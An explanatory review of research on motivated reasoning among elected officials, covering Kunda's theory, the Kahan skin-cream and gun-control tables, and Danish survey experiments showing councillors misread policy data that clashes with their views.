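# Motivated Reasoning among Elected Officials Interpreting Policy Evidence

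## What motivated reasoning is and why politicians might differ from voters

Motivated reasoning means processing information in a way that serves a goal, usually reaching a conclusion one already prefers. Psychologists developed the idea by studying ordinary people. Political scientists then applied it to voters and, more recently, to elected officials, whose interpretations of evidence influence budgets and laws.

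Suppose a town councillor has always favoured public schools over private ones. Before a vote on school funding, a council employee hands her a table of parent satisfaction at two schools. At the public school, 240 parents are happy and 80 are not. At the private school, 102 are happy and 18 are not. The private school did better, with 85 per cent of parents happy against 75, but seeing that takes some division, and the largest number in the table is the public school's 240. If she stops there, she will conclude that the public school did better. A colleague who favours private schools has a reason to work out the percentages, because his first glance gave him an answer he didn't like. Neither is lying, and both would probably say that they just read the table.

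Researchers call her leaning towards public schools a prior attitude, meaning what a person favoured before seeing the evidence. Evidence that supports the attitude is congenial, and evidence that goes against it is uncongenial. The same table is therefore uncongenial to her and congenial to him.

### Two kinds of goal

Most later work starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, in which the psychologist Ziva Kunda (1990) drew together a large and scattered body of experiments. In her account, a person with an accuracy goal wants the right answer, whatever it is, while a person with a directional goal wants a particular answer. Reasoning under either goal is motivated, but political scientists mostly use the term for the directional kind, which is the kind people worry about in politicians.

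On this account, both goals work by influencing what people recall and which rules of inference they apply. People who want to be accurate use the beliefs and methods that seem most appropriate to the problem, while those who want a particular answer use the ones that seem most likely to produce it.

Experimenters create accuracy goals by giving people more reason to avoid a wrong judgment without making any one answer more attractive, for instance by telling them that they will have to defend their judgment to others. People in that position rely less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes. The instruction works only if it comes before people see the information. Trying harder also helps only if people have a better method available, and those with a faulty method may just apply it more thoroughly.

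Kunda argued that people with directional goals, who want to reach a particular conclusion, still try to be rational. They accept the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The bias enters as they gather material for that case. They search memory for support, sometimes combining what they find into a new theory, and don't notice that they would have remembered different things if they had wanted a different conclusion. The result is an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase from earlier work by the psychologists Tom Pyszczynski and Jeff Greenberg.

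It follows that people cannot believe whatever they like. If they cannot put together a case for the conclusion they want, they have to accept the unwelcome one. In one experiment that Kunda reviews, participants read about research linking caffeine to a disease. Those with a reason to dislike the finding (heavy caffeine users who read that caffeine promoted the disease, and light users who read that it protected against it) found the research less persuasive, listed fewer strengths in its methods and rated those methods as less sound. But their ratings were only a little lower, and they could still tell the strong parts of the method from the weak parts.

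Kunda suggests that a wish may influence the memory search only by setting the question. People testing an idea tend to look for cases that fit it, whether or not they care about the answer. Participants who were asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than those who were asked whether they were introverted. So the councillor may only have to ask herself "did the public school do well?" for the 240 happy parents to count as an answer. If that fails, she can ask whether the survey was sloppy, or whether the people who ran it knew what they were doing.

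People tend to judge research more harshly when it goes against their views. In experiments, telling participants to be objective did not change this, but the bias disappeared when they were asked how they would have judged the same research if it had found the opposite. Apparently they either didn't know they were being one-sided or thought, on reflection, that their approach was fine.

An old objection is that the councillor may expect the public school to win rather than want it to. If she has seen twenty years of good public schools, she has grounds for doubting one table, and under Bayesian updating (the rule in probability theory for combining earlier beliefs with new evidence) she should doubt it to some degree. In the 1970s psychologists pointed out that people's prior beliefs could explain every supposed case of motivated reasoning, without any role for their wishes. Kunda replied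 that a single motivational process explains many findings that would otherwise each need a separate explanation. She also cited physiological evidence that is hard to reconcile with a purely intellectual process. In one line of research, people who had argued for something they disagreed with shifted their attitudes to match, but not if a tranquilliser had damped their arousal first.

The reply seems good enough to show that wishes sometimes affect reasoning, but not that they do in any given case. Kunda acknowledged that the evidence for a biased memory search was mostly indirect. She also allowed that wishes and expectations might work through much the same mental processes, which would make them very hard for an observer to tell apart.

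### Misreading, discounting, pretending and disagreeing

Suppose the councillor votes for the public school anyway. We can infer very little from her vote alone about how she handled the data in the table, because the vote has at least four possible explanations.

The politician may have misread the evidence. When asked which school's parents are more satisfied, she wrongly names the public school. This mistake is the easiest kind to study because the question has a correct answer, so researchers can count the errors.

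A councillor may also read the figures correctly but deny that they matter. She may accept that the private school's 85 is higher than the other school's 75, but object that the private school picks its pupils and that parents who pay fees like to think they chose well. In *Same facts, different interpretations*, Gaines, Kuklinski and colleagues (2007) studied American opinion on the Iraq war, measuring separately what people believed had happened and how they interpreted it. They argue that a fact affects a political judgment only once somebody interprets it, and that interpretation gives people room to rationalise. The councillor's objections might be sound, so the evidence of motivated reasoning would be that she raises them only when the private school comes out ahead.

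A third councillor knows that the private school did better and thinks it matters, but she tells the meeting the opposite because her party and her voters expect it. Her reasoning isn't biased. When people do this in a questionnaire, researchers call it expressive responding, which means giving an answer that shows loyalty instead of what one believes. It is an obvious concern with politicians, who spend much of their working lives speaking to audiences. Better evidence doesn't help with someone who already believes it, though such a person may still act on it when the public isn't watching.

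The line between pretending and misjudging is blurry. People often have no ready answer to a survey question and form one when asked. A partisan may then draw on considerations that favor their party and sincerely believe the resulting answer, at least during the survey. According to the research digest PoliSciData, a 2026 review by the political scientist Matthew Graham calls for experiments that isolate why people give partisan answers, which suggests that the question is still unsettled.

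Finally, the councillor may have different priorities. She may accept the figures and agree that satisfied parents are a good thing, but still think that children from rich and poor families should sit in the same classrooms, even if parents are somewhat less satisfied as a result. Data can't prove her wrong about that, because it is a question of values. Elections exist to settle such disagreements, and it would be a mistake to call her view biased, though people who don't share her values may be tempted to.

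Of the four, only misreading and discounting can come from a directional goal. In real politics all four occur together, sometimes in one speech.

### Why officials might be worse, or better

Kunda's theory is about people in general. Elected officials are an unusual group, and there are decent arguments both for expecting them to be more biased than voters and for expecting them to be less so.

Politicians may be more prone to motivated reasoning than voters for three reasons. First, they hold strong attitudes, which make uncongenial evidence more unpleasant and strengthen the directional goal. Second, they know a lot about politics, and on Kunda's account knowledge does not obviously protect against motivated reasoning. People can believe what they want only if they can build a respectable case for it, and a person with twenty years of committee papers to draw on will rarely fail to do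 so. Gaines and colleagues found something similar among ordinary partisans, in that the better informed were more effective at using interpretations to defend the views they already had. Third, politicians are under more pressure to be consistent. A voter can change her mind about private schools without telling anyone, but a councillor who does so has broken a promise, which her opponents can use against her.

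Politicians' jobs also give reasons to think they might interpret evidence better than voters. They regularly work with reports, budgets and performance figures, so they should be able to interpret a table of satisfaction scores. Their mistakes affect other people, which gives them a reason to take care. They also have to justify their decisions in debates, in interviews and at the next election. In laboratory experiments, a standard way to give people an accuracy goal is to tell them they will have to justify their judgments.

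In the laboratory, having to answer to others improves reasoning by giving people a reason to avoid errors and no reason to prefer a particular answer. Politicians seldom face those conditions. A councillor elected to defend public schools answers to people who would like her to find that public schools are good, and she may find it less embarrassing to misread a table than to agree with the other side. Answering to others could therefore make officials more or less accurate, depending on whether their audience cares more about accuracy or loyalty. Practice with figures could also have either effect, because the skill that helps an official read a table also helps her find fault with it.

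These forces could roughly cancel, leaving politicians much like everyone else. To find out, researchers have to measure bias separately from skill, by comparing the gap between how often each group reads congenial and uncongenial results correctly. Overall scores aren't enough, because officials might read tables better than the public and still have the same gap.

### How researchers test officials

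The usual tool is the survey experiment, an experiment run inside a questionnaire. *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*, from the governance research network EGAP, explains that researchers randomly assign respondents to groups, give each group a different version of the material, and compare the answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference between the groups comes from the material, apart from some random noise.

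Random assignment helps separate motivated reasoning from difficulty with numbers. If a few hundred councillors read the school table and supporters of public schools got it wrong more often, the cause might be motivated reasoning, or those councillors might just happen to be less comfortable with percentages. Researchers can't assign political attitudes at random, but they can assign the table's labels at random. Half the councillors see "public school" and "private school", and the other half, the placebo group, see the same numbers under "school A" and "school B", so their political attitudes can't affect how they read the table. If supporters of public schools do badly only when the labels are political, poor arithmetic is not the explanation. Researchers in Denmark gave tables built on this plan to local councillors.

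Survey experiments have limits. According to EGAP, they generally estimate features of a group, not of particular people, so they can show that councillors lean a certain way without showing that any one councillor did. Some respondents click through with minimal effort. Others have already seen the information, as a councillor on the schools committee may well have, so the treatment has little further effect on them.

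Thomas (2022), in *The Advent of Survey Experiments in Politics and International Relations*, distinguishes the internal validity of such a study from its external validity. Internal validity, which random assignment secures, means that the treatment caused the difference among the people who took part. External validity means that the finding holds beyond them, which depends on who took part and on whether people behave in a questionnaire as they do elsewhere. People don't always behave the same way in both. EGAP cites research from Brazil in which information about corruption had very different effects on support for sitting politicians in a survey experiment and in a field experiment in the same setting.

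Recruiting enough participants is especially hard with politicians, which explains why so much of the evidence comes from local councillors. Denmark has about 2,400 councillors in 98 municipalities, and 179 members of its national parliament. If 40 per cent of each agreed to take part and researchers split them into four equal groups, each group would have roughly 245 councillors or 18 members of parliament. If about three quarters of each group read the table correctly, the margin of error for the difference between two groups would be about plus or minus 8 percentage points with 245 councillors per group. With 18 members of parliament per group, it would be about 28 points, too wide to detect anything but a very large bias.

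The 40 per cent is high for national politicians in many countries, who are busy and have staff to keep researchers out. In Belgium, Canada and Israel, Walgrave and Joly (2018) found that current and former top politicians were less likely to take part and regional ones more likely. Even local politicians need some persuading. Giger and Pereira (2025), in *Invitation letters increase response rates in elite surveys*, added a posted letter to the usual email for a random share of local politicians. This raised response rates by 4.6 percentage points in Germany and 2.1 in the United Kingdom, at a cost of about 16 and 37 euros per completed survey, respectively.

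Local politicians in Denmark are real politicians, since nearly all of them represent national parties and municipal budgets make up about half of public spending. But few do the job full time, and many have no ambition for higher office. A member of parliament with a career at stake might defend a position more strongly, or might have an adviser who does the calculations before the member sees the table.

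## Misreading a table of numbers

The councillor's table of satisfied parents follows the pattern of an American experiment on skin cream and gun control. In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) asked why people keep arguing about factual questions, such as whether burning fossil fuels warms the climate, when good evidence is easy to find. A popular explanation is that most people are bad at science and numbers, which implies that people who are good at them should disagree less. The paper compares this with another explanation, that people lean towards whatever conclusion keeps them in good standing with their own side. People who are good with numbers could then use that skill to reach the conclusion they favour, and might end up further from the other side.

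### The skin-cream table

In the spring of 2013 the researchers showed each of 1,111 American adults one small table and asked one question about it. For some participants the table reported an invented trial of a new cream for skin rashes. Rashes sometimes get better or worse by themselves, so the trial compared patients who used the cream for two weeks with patients who didn't. Big Think's *The Smarter We Are, the Dumber About the Facts We Can Be* prints the four counts:

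| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Participants had to decide whether people who used the cream were more likely to get better than people who didn't, or more likely to get worse.

The 223 stands out, and it can quickly mislead readers in two ways. Some read along the top row and see that 223 patients got better with the cream and 75 got worse. The cream seems to work, but this leaves out what happens to untreated rashes. Others read down the first column and see that more patients got better with the cream (223) than without it (107). The cream again seems to work, but this ignores how few untreated patients there were.

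Reading the table correctly means comparing rates. Of the 298 patients who used the cream, 223 (75 per cent) got better, compared with 107 of the 128 who went without it (84 per cent). The number who got better with the cream is larger only because more than twice as many people used it as went without. The McGill Office for Science and Society's *When Numbers Get Politicized* does the same calculation and concludes that the cream didn't work. If anything it did harm, since 25 per cent of the patients who used it got worse, against 16 per cent of the others.

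Kahan and colleagues chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer. They also made a second version with the same numbers but the column headings swapped, so that 223 became the number of cream users who got worse. In that version the cream works, but the shortcuts suggest it does harm. Using both versions stops people from scoring well just because they expect medicines to work.

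Across all versions of the task, including the political ones, 59 per cent of people answered incorrectly, which is worse than guessing. The researchers had also used word problems to measure each person's numeracy, meaning the ability and willingness to reason with numbers. More numerate people did better on the skin-cream version, but even in the more numerate half of the sample only 48 per cent answered correctly, and only people in the top tenth reached 75 per cent. Democrats and Republicans did about equally well on this non-political version, as one would expect.

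### The same numbers about guns

Other participants saw the same four numbers in a table about banning people from carrying concealed handguns in public. The rows were now cities with and without a ban, and the columns gave the number where crime fell or rose in the following year. In one version, crime fell in 223 of the cities with a ban and rose in 75, while it fell in 107 of the cities without one and rose in 21. Crime therefore rose in 25 per cent of the cities with a ban and 16 per cent of the others, which fits the views of American conservatives. With the headings swapped, crime rose in a smaller share of the cities with a ban, which fits the views of liberals.

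Liberal Democrats were more likely to read the table correctly when the numbers favoured the ban, and conservative Republicans when the numbers went against it. Partisans with low numeracy were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the right answer when it fit their politics than when it didn't. The gap was wider among highly numerate partisans, at 45 points.

The extra 20 points came from people using their skill selectively. A highly numerate conservative was 21 points more likely than a less numerate one to see that the ban had done badly, and a highly numerate liberal was 32 points more likely than a less numerate one to see that it had done well. When the right answer was unwelcome, high numeracy added only 3 points for conservatives and 11 for liberals, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. Kahan and colleagues infer that numerate people worked out the rates only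 when their first glance didn't give them an answer they liked. The councillor's colleague, who favours private schools, likewise worked out the rates when he saw the 240 happy parents at the public one.

At least some of the less numerate people tried to read the table and failed. If everyone had ignored the numbers and ticked whatever their side believes, the less numerate would have been right as often as the highly numerate whenever their side's answer was correct, but they were right less often.

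The effect of numeracy is much less certain than the effect of politics. The extra 20 points have a margin of error of 16 points. *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information* (Baker, Patel and colleagues, 2020) also found that Americans' answers to similar tables followed their politics just as much whether or not they were good with numbers.

Kahan and colleagues also found, unexpectedly, that a participant with average political views and average numeracy was about 26 percentage points more likely to answer correctly when the numbers went against the ban. They suggest that many people of all political views expected a gun ban to fail. If so, both expectations and wishes influenced how people read the table, and the two are as hard to separate here as in the older experiments that Kunda reviewed.

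### Danish councillors and two schools

The American participants were ordinary members of the public. *The Role of Evidence in Politics* (Baekgaard, Christensen and colleagues, 2019) reports how Danish city councillors read tables of the same kind. In November 2014, political scientists at Aarhus University emailed a survey to all 2,445 councillors in Denmark, and 954 (39 per cent) answered. Every council had at least one respondent. Left-wing parties were slightly overrepresented, but the respondents were similar to councillors as a whole in gender and size of city.

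Instead of gun control, the researchers used an issue that Danish councils debate all the time, whether public bodies or private companies should provide public services. They measured councillors' prior attitudes with three questions early in the survey, such as whether private providers could do many public jobs better and more cheaply. From these answers, they gave each councillor a score from 0 (strongest support for private provision) to 1 (strongest support for public provision). About a quarter scored exactly 1.

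After some unrelated questions, about half the councillors saw a table about schools and the rest saw one about road maintenance. In the school table, 47 parents were satisfied with one school and 9 were not. At the other, 107 were satisfied and 32 were not. The first school did better, with 84 per cent of its parents satisfied, but as with the skin cream, the largest number in the table belongs to the worse performer. The paper gives the other school's rate as 75 per cent, although the printed counts work out to 77. *Attitudes trump facts in Danish politics*, the university's own account from Aarhus BSS, also gives 77. The difference doesn't change which school did better.

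Councillors read in the table's introduction that the data were fictitious and that the pupils and parents at the two schools were very similar. They then had to choose which school performed best on the basis of this information, without a "don't know" option. Some saw the schools labelled "public" and "private", with the public school ahead for half of them and the private school for the other half. The placebo groups saw the same numbers labelled "school A" and "school B".

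Without political labels, between 73 and 77 per cent of the councillors got the answer right, depending on the table. Their prior attitudes made no significant difference. Most councillors could therefore read such a table when they had no stake in the answer, and neither camp was clearly worse at percentages.

The labels changed this considerably. An estimated 84 to 98 per cent of councillors read the evidence correctly when it best fitted their views, but only 38 to 61 per cent did when it fitted them least. The lower end of that range is worse than guessing. According to Aarhus BSS, 44 per cent of the strongest supporters of the public sector picked the public school even when the private school had done better.

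Two years later, 1,006 members of the Danish public answered the same questions. The table below gives the estimated percentage of correct answers at each end of the attitude scale, calculated from Baekgaard and colleagues' published regression coefficients. "Congenial" refers to people who most favour the sector that did better, and "uncongenial" to those who most favour the other sector.

| Which provider did better | Councillors, congenial | Councillors, uncongenial | Public, congenial | Public, uncongenial |
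|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private school | 98 | 56 | 87 | 40 |
| Public school | 92 | 42 | 90 | 25 |
| Private road contractor | 89 | 38 | 72 | 42 |
| Public road provider | 84 | 61 | 77 | 63 |

Attitudes affected councillors' answers significantly more with labels than without them in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, where the public road provider did better, the difference was in the expected direction but not significant (the p-value was about 0.12, above the usual cut-off of 0.05). Among the public, attitudes had a significant effect in both school comparisons but in neither road comparison. Baekgaard and colleagues found no significant difference between councillors and the public in how strongly attitudes affected their answers.

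These figures describe councillors at the extremes. Most were somewhere in between, but the extremes aren't rare, since a quarter of councillors gave the most pro-public answer to every question. The small size of the groups is a stronger reason for caution. Each contained only around 120 councillors, so the estimates are rough. In the comparison where the private school did better, the margin of error runs from almost no effect of the labels to about twice the estimated effect.

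The 42- and 50-point gaps for schools also overstate the effect of the labels. Even in the school placebo groups, the coefficients imply a gap of about 14 points between the two ends of the attitude scale, in the same direction as the bias. That gap may well be due to chance, but motivated reasoning should be measured by how much the labels widen it. For schools, they widen it by roughly 30 points, which is still a lot for a question with a correct answer.

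Councillors were better at the arithmetic than the public. The published coefficients imply that, at average attitudes, roughly 61 to 67 per cent of the public answered correctly in the placebo groups, about 10 points below the councillors. But councillors' answers depended on their attitudes about as much as the public's did, and in the school experiment the gap by attitude was if anything larger among the public. It is therefore reasonable to think that experience with budgets and reports makes politicians better at reading tables, but the case that it also makes them fairer readers is much weaker.

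Congenial labels also seem to have helped councillors, who did better with them than the placebo groups did without labels. This could happen in at least two ways. A supporter of private schools may dislike his first impression and work out the rates, or he may choose the private school because it is private and be right by luck. Baekgaard and colleagues didn't design the experiment to tell these apart, and they accept that some councillors may have used the label as a shortcut. A councillor who did so still based her answer on her attitude, but she may not have reasoned about the numbers at all, in which case her answer isn't an example of motivated reasoning.

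### A second table, probably from the same survey

*Motivated reasoning and policy information* (Christensen and Moynihan, 2020) also seems at first to confirm the result. Participants saw a table comparing two providers of elder care, which Danish councils are also responsible for. One provider satisfied 83 per cent of its users and the other about 75 per cent. For some participants the providers were labelled as municipal and private, and for others as "supplier A" and "supplier B".

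Attitudes again strongly affected the answers, but only when the table had political labels. Councillors' estimated chance of answering correctly rose from 57 per cent when the information conflicted most with their attitudes to 92 per cent when it fitted them best. For the public, it rose from 32 to 83 per cent. The gap was 35 points for councillors and 51 for the public, but the difference between these gaps was not statistically significant. It would be a mistake to conclude that politicians are less biased than the public from this experiment, or more biased from the road experiment.

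Christensen and Moynihan had answers from 889 councillors, many of whom almost certainly also read the school and road tables. Both studies invited all 2,445 councillors by email, collected their data in late 2014, and measured attitudes with the same three questions. Julian Christensen is an author of both papers, and three of his co-authors on the school and road paper are thanked in a footnote to the elder-care paper for helping to collect the data on politicians.

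If both papers used the same survey, the elder-care result shows that the pattern holds for another service and another set of numbers, but not that it would appear in a new group of politicians. Anything unusual about the councillors who chose to reply in 2014 would affect both papers. The survey also included experiments on the amount of evidence and on giving reasons, so some councillors would have read several of these tables in one sitting, and practice may have changed how they read the later ones.

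The two papers used different samples of the Danish public, both supplied by the polling company YouGov. The elder-care paper used 2,109 people questioned in December 2016, and the school paper used 1,006 questioned the month before. The bias is therefore better confirmed by independent evidence among the Danish public than among Danish politicians.

### Invented data and quick answers

The councillors knew that the providers in the tables were fictitious, so they had little reason to be careful. An official who skims a made-up table might study a real one. Baekgaard and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that partisans tend to treat factual survey questions as questions of opinion, and they accept that attitudes might matter less when more is at stake. But the councillors also had no real school to defend. A councillor reading about a school in her own town, which she opened and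 whose head teacher she knows, could want a particular answer much more.

The task was also quick and rather artificial. Christensen and Moynihan point out that the two providers' satisfaction rates were close, and that mistakes often have more serious consequences in real policymaking. A real council report would probably include percentages checked by staff. Officials then wouldn't have to work them out, but they could still misread other parts of a long report or question whether a percentage was the right one to look at. The experiments measure how attitudes affect the reading of evidence that takes some work to understand, but they don't directly estimate how often officials misread evidence in their jobs.

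Asking councillors about public and private provision earlier in the survey may have made them think about their attitudes more than they otherwise would. Baekgaard and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that political attitudes are hardly less prominent in a real council debate. That seems right for council debates, but it also means the results may not carry over to routine business, where nobody is thinking about public and private provision. Such business probably accounts for a large share of what councils read.

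The results also come only from local politicians, so they don't show whether a minister would have more or less of this bias than a councillor. Baekgaard and colleagues call for the same tests on members of national parliaments.

### Civil servants in Flanders and politicians elsewhere

Migchelbrink, Raymaekers and colleagues (2024), in *Public officials' motivated reasoning and their interpretation of policy information*, used the Danish design in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium. In the summer of 2022 they invited 1,556 unelected civil servants with policy jobs in the Flemish government, and 438 completed the survey. Participants were asked to imagine writing advice on which of two schemes, for road maintenance or elderly care, the government should extend to the whole region. One scheme had satisfied 83 per cent of its users and the other 75 per cent. Some participants learned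 that one provider was public and the other private, while the rest saw only "organisation A" and "organisation B".

The civil servants were very good at identifying the better provider. In the placebo groups, about 11 per cent chose the wrong one. When the providers were labelled public and private, 10.8 per cent chose wrongly if the private provider had done better and 5.5 per cent if the public one had. The researchers found no clear support for their hypothesis of biased reading. Within the four groups, the only significant link between political attitudes and accuracy was in a placebo group. It was probably due to chance, because the providers in that group had no public or private labels that could provoke political bias.

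Only about 18 of the 221 civil servants who saw political labels got the answer wrong, so there were few errors in which a bias could appear. Migchelbrink and colleagues also say their sample was big enough to detect only medium or large effects. A small bias could easily have gone unnoticed, but one as large as that among Danish councillors would probably have been visible because it would have produced many more wrong answers.

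In a second experiment, the same civil servants compared two student housing projects after reading that there was limited, some or strong political interest in their advice. Strong interest had no significant effect on how many people chose correctly or on how much their attitudes influenced their choices, although the researchers had expected it to make people more careful.

Civil servants may have done better in the Flemish study because they have a professional duty to be neutral, while politicians win office by taking sides. But the study also changed the country and the wording of the task, and 92 per cent of its participants had university degrees. Any of these might explain the better results. Migchelbrink and colleagues also describe research from 2022 by Lerusse and Van de Walle, which compared local politicians with public officials on their preferences for local or non-local service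 providers. It found no substantial difference in how far motivated reasoning affected the two groups.

Some of the evidence on politicians in other countries is less direct. Christensen and Moynihan cite a 2017 study which found that sitting politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were at least as prone as the public to a range of common errors of judgment. This is a reason to doubt that winning an election, even to a higher office than a Danish council seat, makes people better at reasoning in general. But people can make these errors without wanting any particular conclusion, so the study provides little evidence about whether those politicians would misread a table because they disliked the answer.

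## More evidence, demands for reasons and changes of criterion

The Danish councillors who misread the school and road tables had one comparison to go on, and nobody asked them to explain their answers. In a real council they would usually have more evidence, and they would have to defend their reading of it to people who disagree. When the Aarhus researchers tested the effects of adding evidence and demanding reasons, councillors' attitudes mattered more in both tests, although the result is much firmer for demanding reasons. The researchers had expected both changes to correct most of the errors.

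### One result, three or five

The third experiment by Baekgaard and colleagues concerned rehabilitation after injuries, another service that Danish councils are responsible for. Councillors saw how many treatments had succeeded and failed at a public centre and a private one, and had to choose the centre that performed better. Some saw figures for one kind of treatment, some for three and some for five. The same centre was ahead for every treatment a councillor saw, with a success rate of about 83 per cent against about 75, so councillors who saw more figures had more evidence for the same answer.

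The researchers expected attitudes to matter less as the number of rows of evidence increased. They relied partly on work by Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson, who had found a tipping point beyond which people can no longer ignore information that contradicts their views. That tipping point depends on the share of information that is unwelcome, so applying it to the total amount of evidence was a guess, though a reasonable one.

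The guess was wrong. When the private centre did better, the gap in correct answers between the councillors who had most reason to like the result and those who had least widened from 28 percentage points with one row to 50 with five. Most of the growth came from the first group, whose estimated share of correct answers rose from 77 per cent to 92 per cent. The share changed little among councillors who had least reason to like the result.

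The statistical evidence for this is weak. Baekgaard and colleagues compared three rows with one, and five rows with one, separately for the private and the public centre. When the private centre did better, the difference between five rows and one was significant at the usual level, and the difference between three rows and one just missed (p = 0.068). When the public centre did better, the gap grew by a similar amount, but neither comparison came close to significance. Each of the six groups had only about 160 councillors, so the estimates are rough. It seems safe to conclude that more evidence didn't reduce the bias, but much less safe to say that it made the bias worse. Among the Danish public, the number of rows didn't significantly change the effect of attitudes, but the public's reaction also didn't differ significantly from the councillors'.

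Each row gave raw counts, so councillors who saw five rows also had five times as much arithmetic to do. In his doctoral dissertation, *Let's look at the facts*, Christensen (2018) suggests that the longer tables may have overwhelmed councillors, who then relied on the labels "public" and "private" without doing the calculations. Baekgaard and colleagues offer two other explanations. Five unwelcome results may be more uncomfortable than one, giving people a stronger motive to resist them. Or a longer table may require more deliberate thought, which people can use to defend a conclusion as well as to test it. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right, and it had no placebo groups to show how councillors with no stake in the answer would have handled five rows.

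It matters which explanation is right. If the problem was discomfort, a council employee can do little about it. If the problem was arithmetic, she could work out the percentages beforehand, and five clear results might then persuade people who were not persuaded by the raw counts.

### Asking for reasons

In laboratory studies since Kunda's review, demands for reasons have also made people less sure of themselves and more willing to see valid arguments on both sides of a political issue. Some scholars had therefore recommended such demands as a way to make policymakers take unwelcome evidence seriously, but almost all the research was on students and other members of the public.

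Christensen and Moynihan tested the idea on councillors, using their table of satisfaction with two suppliers of elder care. They added groups who saw the same political labels but knew before seeing the table that they would have to write an argument for their choice. The argument should suit a discussion with someone who thought the other supplier performed best. The researchers specified an opponent because discussing politics with people on one's own side can strengthen motivated reasoning.

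The table below gives the estimated percentage of correct answers at the two ends of the attitude scale.

| | Most uncongenial | Most congenial | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillors, no reasons required | 57 | 92 | 35 |
| Councillors, reasons required | 44 | 98 | 54 |
| Public, no reasons required | 32 | 83 | 51 |
| Public, reasons required | 47 | 81 | 34 |

Having to give reasons increased the effect of attitudes by 19 points among councillors, which was statistically significant, and reduced it by 17 points among the public, which was only marginally so (p = 0.09). The difference between the two groups' reactions was significant with or without controls for age, gender and education. Councillors reading the most unwelcome figures were right only 44 per cent of the time, less often than if they had guessed at random.

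This is the main evidence that politicians interpret policy evidence worse than voters do, and it applies only when they have to give reasons. When nobody asked for reasons, the two groups' gaps did not differ significantly. Even the councillors' 54-point gap was only about as large as the one the public showed when not asked for reasons. The councillors differed from the public in that asking them for reasons, the standard remedy for bias, made their bias worse. The finding rests on a single experiment, and researchers should repeat it with other politicians before anyone relies on it heavily.

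A second experiment is evidence against the idea that the councillors resented the extra work and answered carelessly. In late 2016, 718 councillors compared a public and a private school on a web page with ten closed boxes, which held the two schools' results on five measures. They had to click on a box to see inside, so the researchers could record how many boxes they opened and how long they looked. Asking for a written justification did not make people open more boxes, but there was little room for an increase, since 72 per cent of the councillors and 76 per cent of the public opened all ten. Councillors who had to justify their answer did spend longer on the information, an average of 29.3 seconds compared with 24.3 seconds for those who didn't, an increase of 21 per cent. The public's average rose from 14.4 to 16.5 seconds, an increase of 15 per cent that just missed statistical significance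 (p = 0.054).

Councillors who must give reasons seem to try harder, but it is less clear what they do with the extra time, because the reading times and the errors come from different experiments two years apart. Kunda's account could explain why more effort would come with more bias, since extra time also helps people build a case for the answer they want. Christensen and Moynihan had asked participants what they would emphasise in the table to persuade the other person. A politician could easily take that as a request to debate and start collecting points for her side. Members of the public read the same words, but they may be less likely to respond this way because few of them debate as part of their job.

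### Does the job teach it?

The same instruction could have opposite effects for at least two reasons. People with unusually firm opinions may be more likely to go into politics, or the job may change how they respond when someone asks for their reasons. Christensen and Moynihan did not design their experiment to distinguish between these explanations, but they looked for clues in their data.

When members of the public had to give reasons, bias fell mainly among those most interested in politics. This suggests that politicians don't react badly because they care so much about politics. If they did, the most interested members of the public should have reacted in a similar way.

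Having to give reasons significantly increased the bias of experienced councillors but made no significant difference to that of newcomers. The newcomers, about 39 per cent of the councillors, had first won a seat a year before the survey, and the rest had served for at least five years. Christensen and Moynihan infer that politicians gradually learn to think and behave "like a politician". Politicians who change their minds risk being called flip-floppers, so after some years in office they may take a request for reasons as a request to defend their existing position.

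Research on judges provides some indirect support. Christensen cites research from 2016 in which Kahan and other colleagues tested American state judges. Like the public, the judges followed their political outlook on questions such as climate change and legalising marijuana. Their outlook made no difference when they had to interpret a statute, as they do at work. A judge's job is to put political attitudes aside, whereas a councillor's job is partly to act on them, so the two may learn opposite habits.

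Still, the case for the role explanation is only suggestive. The researchers compared newcomers with veterans after seeing the main result, and a significant effect in one group with no significant effect in a smaller group doesn't establish that the two groups differ. Veterans have also stood for election again and won. If parties and voters tend to drop councillors who waver, the veterans will be more stubborn even if the job taught them nothing. Interest in politics is also an imperfect measure of what makes a person run for office, which could be ambition or party loyalty. Christensen proposes two better tests. Researchers could compare people who narrowly won an election with people who narrowly lost, or remind a random share of politicians of their role before they read the evidence.

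The participants' written arguments partly show how experienced councillors defended their views. Newly elected councillors and members of the public gave much the same kinds of argument whether or not they liked the figures. Experienced councillors, by contrast, tended to cite the satisfaction data when the figures suited them. When the figures didn't, they wrote more often about conditions in local government, such as fairness or the training staff should be expected to have.

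This makes the 54-point gap harder to interpret. A veteran might see that the private supplier satisfied more users, but still choose the municipal one and write that its staff are better trained. He would be discounting the evidence rather than misreading it, although the question asked for a judgment based on the information in the table. The experiment counts both discounting and misreading as wrong answers, so some of the extra errors may come from councillors who read the table correctly.

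### Changing what counts

When evidence covers more than one goal, an official can reach the answer she wants without getting anything wrong, by deciding that the goal on which her side did well is the important one. Christensen and four colleagues designed an experiment to see whether Danish councillors do this.

The councillors saw the test scores and the pupils' well-being at two schools and had to say which school performed better overall. One school was ahead on test scores and the other on well-being, so neither answer was wrong. Each councillor's choice showed which goal she ranked higher. Some councillors saw "school A" and "school B", while others learned that one school was public and the other private. The researchers also varied which school was ahead on which goal.

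With the neutral labels, supporters of public provision tended to rank well-being above test scores, and supporters of private provision tended to do the reverse. This looks like an ordinary difference in values. But when the labels revealed that the public school had better test scores and the private school had happier pupils, the vast majority of supporters of public provision put test scores first, while supporters of private provision gave more weight to well-being. When the public school was ahead on well-being, each group could keep its usual ranking and still prefer its own kind of school, and the original difference between them grew.

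Each of these answers is defensible on its own. The bias shows only when comparing the groups, which, apart from the version they saw, differed only by chance. No one can tell which councillors changed their priorities, because each saw only one version. A colleague who hears a single speech about the importance of test scores is even less able to detect the bias, because he has nothing to compare the speech with.

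The journal article on this experiment came out in 2018. Christensen, Dahlmann and colleagues (2019) published a two-page correction under the same title, *How Do Elected Officials Evaluate Performance?*, so the corrected version is the better source for exact figures.

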